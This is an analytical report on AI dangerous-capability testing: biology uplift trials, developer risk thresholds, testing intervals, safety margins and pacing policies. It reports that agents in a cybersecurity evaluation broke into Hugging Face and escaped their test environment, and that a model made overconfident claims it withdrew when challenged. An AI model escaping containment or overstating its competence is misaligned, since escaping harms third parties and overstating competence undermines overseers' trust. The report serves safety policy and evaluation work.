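Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons the researchers made. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the stage was higher in the AI group. Those 21 results overlap heavily, since anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI probably helped a little, but the data are also compatible with no help.

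The trial was too small to rule out an effect on the whole sequence large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people across the two groups succeeded. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, which doubles the odds, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. It would have detected a rise to 17.4%, which triples the odds, 73% of the time.

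The results also show why help with one task may barely raise the chance of completing the whole sequence. Of the 42 people without AI who grew cells successfully, only five completed the sequence. If AI had raised the success rate for growing cells to 68.8% and changed nothing else, the completion rate would have risen only from 6.6% to about 8.2%, assuming the additional people then did as well as the others. Even if everyone had grown cells, the completion rate would have reached only about 12% on the same assumption.

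### Were hands or answers the bottleneck?

One explanation for the result is that physical skill, materials and time limit what novices can do, however good the advice they get. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as we would expect if people learn laboratory technique largely by watching. Experiments with living cells also take days, so a novice gets far fewer attempts than someone searching a program for flaws. Outside the trial, a novice would also have to find a laboratory and supplies, and face harder versions of some tasks. If these are the limits, scores on knowledge tests could keep rising for years with little effect on what novices achieve.

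The trial only partly supports this explanation. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models often failed to recommend the right materials, a task that needs no manual skill. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

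*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analyses the participants' conversations with the models. It finds that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Incorrect advice was therefore part of the bottleneck, and that part has since shrunk.

The trial is a weak guide to current models because most of the models that participants used are now well over a year old, and the newest became available only four days before the trial ended. But better answers may still not be enough to help novices. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A novice may also fail to notice a wrong answer that a virologist would reject at once.

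### What could happen when a bottleneck eases

While one obstacle remains, progress on the others can accumulate without any visible effect, as in the simulations of coupled parts. An Anthropic trial of Claude Mythos Preview may illustrate this. Participants wrote laboratory plans with a model's help, and graders counted the critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin the work. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of the model, reports that plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, but that nobody produced a complete plan.

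If such failures occur independently of one another, then

chance that a plan has no critical failure ≈ e^(−average number of failures)

| Average number of critical failures | Chance of a plan with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

Cutting the average number of failures per plan from 6.6 to 4.3 barely changes the share of plans that are usable. An equally large cut, from 2.8 to 0.5, raises that share from 6% to 61%. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is probably not true in practice, and someone would still have to carry out a usable plan.

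The physical obstacles could ease too. A model that watched through a camera could correct a novice's technique as they worked, and Hong and colleagues suggest that interfaces such as augmented reality may convey practical skills better than text does. A new interface is software, so a company could add it to an existing model in one update. Laboratory robots would reduce the need for manual skill. SecureBio already tests whether models can write the code that controls such a robot, and GPT-5.5 performed strongly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. Simulations are easier than real laboratories, where equipment fails and samples become contaminated.

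How much a better model would help someone depends on what other obstacles they face. Someone starting from nothing also lacks equipment, supplies and probably money, so better guidance would remove only one of several obstacles. Someone who already works in a laboratory may lack only advice, so a better model could make a difference almost immediately. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio thought the model's refusals to give practical details probably limited its value to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its help with planning. A trial of novices cannot measure the risk from experienced people.

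### How developers judged their models in 2026

Anthropic sorts models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

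Since Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic has taken precautions because it could no longer confidently rule out the lower level of danger, CB-1. It treats models as CB-1 out of caution and still finds it hard to say whether they really pass that threshold. The higher threshold, CB-2, has also become harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. In November it also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

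OpenAI uses different levels. It rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in biology, "High" for biological and chemical risk, below the top level, "Critical".

Anthropic's judgments about CB-2 rely heavily on small panels of experts. The experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, the choice of reviewer could affect the result more than the choice of model.

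In another exercise, Anthropic gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of the two teams with plant-disease specialists from those of the three teams without. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But the specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had missed. In tests of weapon design, Mythos 5.1 also made optimistic claims that it withdrew when challenged, so its mistakes were more likely to go uncorrected when the user didn't know enough to object.

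Later results from this kind of exercise again show quick progress on one measure and little on another. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's graders, who estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

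In May 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the CB-2 threshold from giving significant help with new weapons to replacing scarce experts. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this made the threshold strictly harder to reach. Verdicts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and a run of models judged below CB-2 is weaker evidence of slow progress than it seems.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but points out that Anthropic has not said what result would have put it above. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' remaining failures, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would reveal the resulting jump in advance. His doubt is reasonable because Anthropic's verdict depends on a short list of weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misplaced confidence and mistakes that only experts catch.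 If these weaknesses are what hold a model back, its ratings could stay modest until shortly before a developer corrects them. Rating each weakness separately would give more warning than a single verdict on the threshold.

The tests may also understate some progress. Anthropic removes safety training from the models its experts test so they don't refuse to answer, and it suspects that this makes some of the weaknesses worse. The same weaknesses make models less useful to medical researchers, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix them.

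## How often to test for dangerous capabilities

People rely on a test result until the next test, but newer models may become much more capable in the meantime. AI developers dealt with this in their first safety policies by setting an amount of growth after which they would test again. They have since dropped most of those numbers, and current laws largely let developers decide when to test.

### Triggers in the early policies

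Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

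This formula converts a compute trigger into months:

months between tests = 12 × ln(trigger) ÷ ln(growth per year)

The estimates of Bengio and colleagues imply that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, while Scher's much higher estimate implies 300-fold.

| Trigger | At 10-fold growth a year | At 30-fold | At 300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 1.5 months |
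| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.2 months | 4.9 months | 2.9 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.8 months |

At 10- to 30-fold growth a year, Anthropic and DeepMind would reach their three-month limits before their compute limits. OpenAI would reach its twofold trigger in roughly three months too. At current growth rates, all three policies therefore call for tests about four times a year.

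Tests triggered by growth in effective compute become more frequent when progress speeds up. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. A rule requiring a test after each fourfold increase would then call for one every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. Under a six-month rule, effective compute would grow ninefold between tests instead of threefold.

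Effective compute is hard to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount, effective compute that had been growing tenfold a year would now be growing ten-million-fold a year, which is not believable. Other changes may have contributed to the faster fall, such as training newer models on more text that resembles OpenAI's code. But if effective compute is growing even somewhat faster than 30-fold a year, a compute trigger should now be reached sooner than the middle column of the table shows.

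Developers could use the loss as a trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that this loss measures a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Models learn much of their skill at science problems and programming in a later stage of reinforcement learning, which a developer could greatly expand without changing this loss.

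### The rules in 2026

Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval for testing from three months to six in October 2024. Its current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, contains no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy sets deadlines for these reports but doesn't set how often the tests behind them must take place.

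OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which contains the definition of "Critical" that the company applied to GPT-6 Astra, drops the twofold trigger. It covers every new frontier model, and smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain. DeepMind's September 2025 version uses alert thresholds. DeepMind aims to test its strongest models regularly and to set each threshold low enough to flag any model that could reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, DeepMind may test more often or lower the threshold. This approach is sensible, but the framework gives no figures for the interval or the threshold.

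The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. For their most capable models, they generally update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model at release, but it sets no interval for tests.

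The rules differ most over models that a company uses but has not released:

| Rule | Does it cover models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, if Anthropic decides that a model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed; the analysis is due within 30 days of that decision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, for important AI agents that substantially advance what models can do |
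| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, for large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | It covers the development of models meant for the EU market, but generally not a model that never reaches that market |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Yes; developers send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

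Anthropic's 30 days start when the company makes a decision about a model's risks, not when its staff start using the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version, describes a similar condition in that version, which also leaves the judgement to Anthropic. The internal rule doesn't cover biological weapons either, and the policy sets thresholds for four abilities that don't include cyberattack. Leaving out cyberattack is odd after a year in which it produced the clearest jumps. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, it noted that its scaling policy had not required this.

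Internal use matters to the timing of tests because a developer's strongest model is often unreleased. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. A rule requiring tests only at release would have allowed them to use it for all six weeks without a test.

### What an interval has to cover

Suppose we measure a model's ability by the length of the cyberattack tasks it can finish, and that this length doubles every T months. Between two tests, it grows by

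growth between tests = 2^(interval ÷ T)

If a jump worth several extra months of progress also arrives between the tests, the growth is

growth with a jump = 2^((interval + jump) ÷ T)

AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, and Epoch AI's best estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend was seven months. Using these two figures:

| Time between tests | Growth on trend | Growth with a seven-month jump |
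|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 16.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4.4 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 week | 1.03 times | 2.9 times |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that progress is steady apart from a single jump, that the tests measure ability exactly, and that nobody finds a better way to use the model between tests.

Testing monthly instead of every six months roughly halves the growth between tests, with or without a jump. But the jump multiplies that growth by 2.8 whatever the interval, so even a developer that tested every day would have to allow for a nearly threefold increase between tests. Testing weekly instead of monthly takes more than four times as many tests and lowers the growth including the jump only from 3.3-fold to 2.9-fold.

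The size of the next jump is also much less certain than the interval between tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the jump for Mythos Preview ranged from 3 to 13 months of progress. With monthly tests, total growth from one test to the next would be 1.8 times for a jump at the low end and 7.9 times for one at the high end. A developer who already tests monthly therefore has more to gain from preparing for a large jump than from testing more often.

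More frequent tests shorten the time a jump goes unnoticed. If a jump is equally likely to come on any day, it stays hidden for three months on average with tests every six months, and for about two weeks with monthly tests. Earlier detection is valuable when the model is already in use and the developer can still restrict it, but much less so if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

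The interval between tests also has to shrink as progress speeds up. METR's latest doubling time for software tasks is 3.6 months. At that pace, ability grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months even without a jump. To limit growth between tests to a factor of 2.4, a developer would have to test every four and a half months.

### Setting a safety margin

A developer can prepare for a jump by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. The margin has to cover growth until the next test, a possible jump, the time needed to put safeguards in place, and error in the test itself:

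margin = 2^((interval + jump + response time) ÷ T) × test error

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can finish 40-hour attacks, and safeguards take three months to build. Suppose also that a test may understate ability by a factor of two, which is about the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates, and that the developer allows for a jump equal to seven months of progress. If the developer tests every six months, it has to act when a test shows a horizon of 1.9 hours, about 1/21 of the dangerous level. If it tests every month, it can wait until the horizon reaches 3.9 hours, about a tenth of that level.

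Such margins can make developers impose precautions long before they are needed. If no jump comes and the test was accurate, a model that has just reached 1.9 hours is still almost 21 months of ordinary progress away from the danger line. The developer may spend all that time turning away legitimate customers or holding back a useful product. With monthly tests, this period shrinks to about 16 months. The main benefit of frequent testing may therefore be that it lets a developer impose precautions later without taking more risk.

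Anthropic's first policy included a margin of this kind. It aimed to raise the alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. Tests came at every fourfold increase, which left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, or between one and a half and two months of progress if effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. At those rates, a seven-month jump is equivalent to a 3.8- to 7.3-fold increase, so a margin large enough for both the testing interval and the jump would have been 15- to 29-fold.

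The buffer was also hard to use. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reading of the evidence was reasonable in 2024, but no longer held for cyberattacks by 2026.

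DeepMind expects large-scale research to improve general ability fairly smoothly, so a small margin is easier to defend there than for a narrow skill that developers improve mostly as a by-product. Developers could therefore use different margins for different dangers. Cyberattack needs a wider margin than biology, because models have recently jumped in cyberattack ability, while biology test scores have barely moved since the spring.

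### What a calendar misses

A developer can test on schedule and still underestimate a model's abilities. The same review found that some of Anthropic's evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small. But a test that understates ability by a factor of two misses 4.7 months of progress at AISI's doubling time. Moving from six-monthly to monthly tests shortens the interval by five months, so a developer could lose nearly all of that benefit if rushing the monthly tests made them understate ability this much.

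Anthropic said it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It had finished one round three days after the three-month deadline, and the extra days had allowed better elicitation. A three-day delay is a weak reason to add three months, especially as progress was about to speed up. Anthropic could have kept the shorter interval for quick tests and allowed more time for thorough ones.

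Users can also get more out of a model after the test. Under AISI's token limit, GPT-5.5 did not solve one of the six longest cyber tasks every time, but without the limit it did. Testing only new models would miss this difference. Old models need retesting when token prices fall or better scaffolds appear, and testers should use budgets that a determined attacker could afford by the time of the next test.

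Once a test is saturated, running it more often gives no warning. Models also keep improving while designers build a replacement. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models improve about twofold in that period. If a new range takes five months to build and has to remain difficult for another year, its designers need to aim about twelve times beyond what models can do when work begins. A testing schedule should therefore include dates for starting work on the next test, well before models pass the current one.

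#### The costs of testing more often

Automated tests mostly need computing time, but the most informative tests need people who are hard to find. Only a few specialists can judge whether a model's plan for a weapon would work. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory took a summer, so nobody could repeat it every month.

More tests also bring more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting danger, a developer who tests every six months has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and one who tests monthly has a 46% chance. After several false alarms, staff may start explaining away real ones. The usual remedy is to repeat the test or require a second kind of evidence, which adds a few days but prevents most false alarms.

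Testing can itself be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. If each large cyber evaluation carries some risk that agents escape, running twelve a year is riskier than running two, unless the developer also isolates its test systems better.

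These costs are a reason to combine automated tests with expert ones. Developers can run cheap automated tests at every checkpoint or every few weeks, and bring in experts on a slower schedule or as soon as the automated results rise faster than expected. The lighter tests in the EU's code would allow this, as would OpenAI's framework, which combines automated tests with more thorough studies. This approach fails if the automated tests miss the relevant ability, as Irregular's short tasks missed most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

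### Testing during training

A jump between two released models may have arrived in smaller steps while the developer was training the second one. If a 2.8-fold, seven-month jump builds up evenly over ten checkpoints, ability rises by about 11% from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who tests all ten can stop training partway, but one who tests only the finished model sees the whole gain at once.

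Real jumps may not build up like this. In the small models Howe studied, copying appeared almost entirely between two checkpoints, though broad skills such as hacking probably grow more evenly. Early checkpoints also perform poorly until the developer fine-tunes them, so testing each one properly takes extra work.

During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be very strong, so it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before making an early version widely available to staff. This was the first time it had arranged such a review. A day is too short to reveal problems that appear only in long tasks. Testing one early checkpoint is also not enough, since a later one did better on AISI's cyber ranges.

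In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a fixed rule under which the developer would regularly send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a checkpoint's exact weights. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime, because having to stop would give the developer a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

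This rule would close much of the gap over internal models, because the waiting period would start when the developer submits a checkpoint, not when the company decides that it is risky. The developer would still have to judge when a new family of models is "substantially more capable" than the last one, although annawang proposes a penalty for claims that turn out to be wrong. The waiting period also guarantees only time for testing, so a developer could spend ten days on poor tests and still meet the rule.

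Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for a law that, as quoted by Lifland, would among other things have companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. At the start of training there is no model to test, so the assessment would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models. Forecasts made with the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues might give two to eight months of warning before an ability appears, at current growth rates. That is long enough to prepare some safeguards, but the method has not been shown to work for complex attacks.

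### Triggers based on component abilities

A model may fail every test of a whole attack until it gains the last skill it needs. Developers can get earlier notice by testing each necessary skill separately and deciding in advance which combination of skills will trigger a response. For example, if an attack requires four skills and a model has mastered three, the developer could test the fourth at every checkpoint and start building safeguards immediately.

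Suppose, as in the replication example, that the model succeeds at each of the three skills 90% of the time and at the fourth 2% of the time. A trigger requiring a 10% success rate on the whole attack would not fire until the success rate on the fourth skill reached 14%. A trigger requiring three of the four skills would already have fired, though this might be years too early if the fourth skill stalls.

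Current results suggest which skills to watch, such as avoiding detection in a cyberattack and strategic judgement in biology. A clear improvement in either should prompt a full evaluation, even if the average score hardly changes.

Component triggers have two drawbacks. Testers may leave out a route that doesn't require the missing skill, such as a replicating agent stealing computers instead of renting them. Each additional trigger also adds another chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test round, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 64%. So it makes sense for a component trigger to lead to closer testing and preparation, and for the developer to restrict the model only on stronger evidence.

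### The warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations from the previous few days and a decision made the night before. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. On 1 September, 25 days later, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

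This was early notice in one sense, because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule the ability out, without waiting for proof, and outsiders learned of the danger before anyone could buy access. If tests had been required only before release, OpenAI could have kept using Astra internally under the weaker controls. Quarterly tests could also have missed it, because OpenAI released Sol and Astra only about two months apart.

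In another sense, the warning came late, because the tests showed that an existing model was probably already dangerous rather than predicting that a future one would be. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower and had published nothing about it to indicate that the next model would reach the higher level. Anyone who wanted several months to prepare would have needed a wider margin, or a forecast based on Sol and earlier checkpoints of Astra.

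OpenAI spent part of the following weeks strengthening its safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the model's rules on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who tried ten times would still get through at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including automatic monitoring and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

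It is hard to tell how much time the warning itself gained, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for concern. News coverage that day, including Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later said that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the break-in. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

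### Slowing down to make time

Slower progress, like more frequent testing, reduces how much ability grows between tests. If the doubling time rose from 4.7 months to 9.4, ability would grow by a factor of about 1.6 between six-monthly tests instead of 2.4. Testing every three months at the old pace would have the same effect. Slower progress also gives people more time to build safeguards and new tests, which more frequent testing does not.

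Anthropic took two steps in this direction on 30 November 2026. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. As an experiment, Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

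The two measures sound similar in size, but the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI may develop, expects very different effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the group's median estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
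| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Developers can make up most of the time lost to the training delay, because it happens only once and research continues while the run waits. The waiting period applies to every model, so it repeatedly interrupts the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. These estimates come from a model of AI progress with very uncertain inputs, and those for the waiting periods assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of fast progress. Lifland thinks this model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. But even if all progress had stopped for the six weeks, the tasks that AI models can finish would be only about 18% shorter than otherwise, assuming that task length doubles every 4.7 months.

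Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as the starting point for a legal waiting period, so the 14-day experiment is much shorter than the wait he recommends for the whole industry. Häggström considers the experiment hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the dangerous stage, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland is more favourable, partly because the experiment gives the company practice, but would make the period longer.

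Two weeks is also short for testing. Under the EU's code, at least 20 working days, or about four weeks, is a sign that evaluators have had enough time for most methods. Anthropic's waiting period restricts only research on more capable models, so staff can use a new model for other work before such an evaluation could finish. A 60-day period would leave room for a full evaluation, a second attempt with better elicitation, and some work on any problems the testers found.

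Lifland's group doubts that tests should determine how fast AI development proceeds. It prefers capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research to blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A cap works even when testers underestimate a model. But it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and it would not show whether a particular model is safe to release, so developers would still need the tests.
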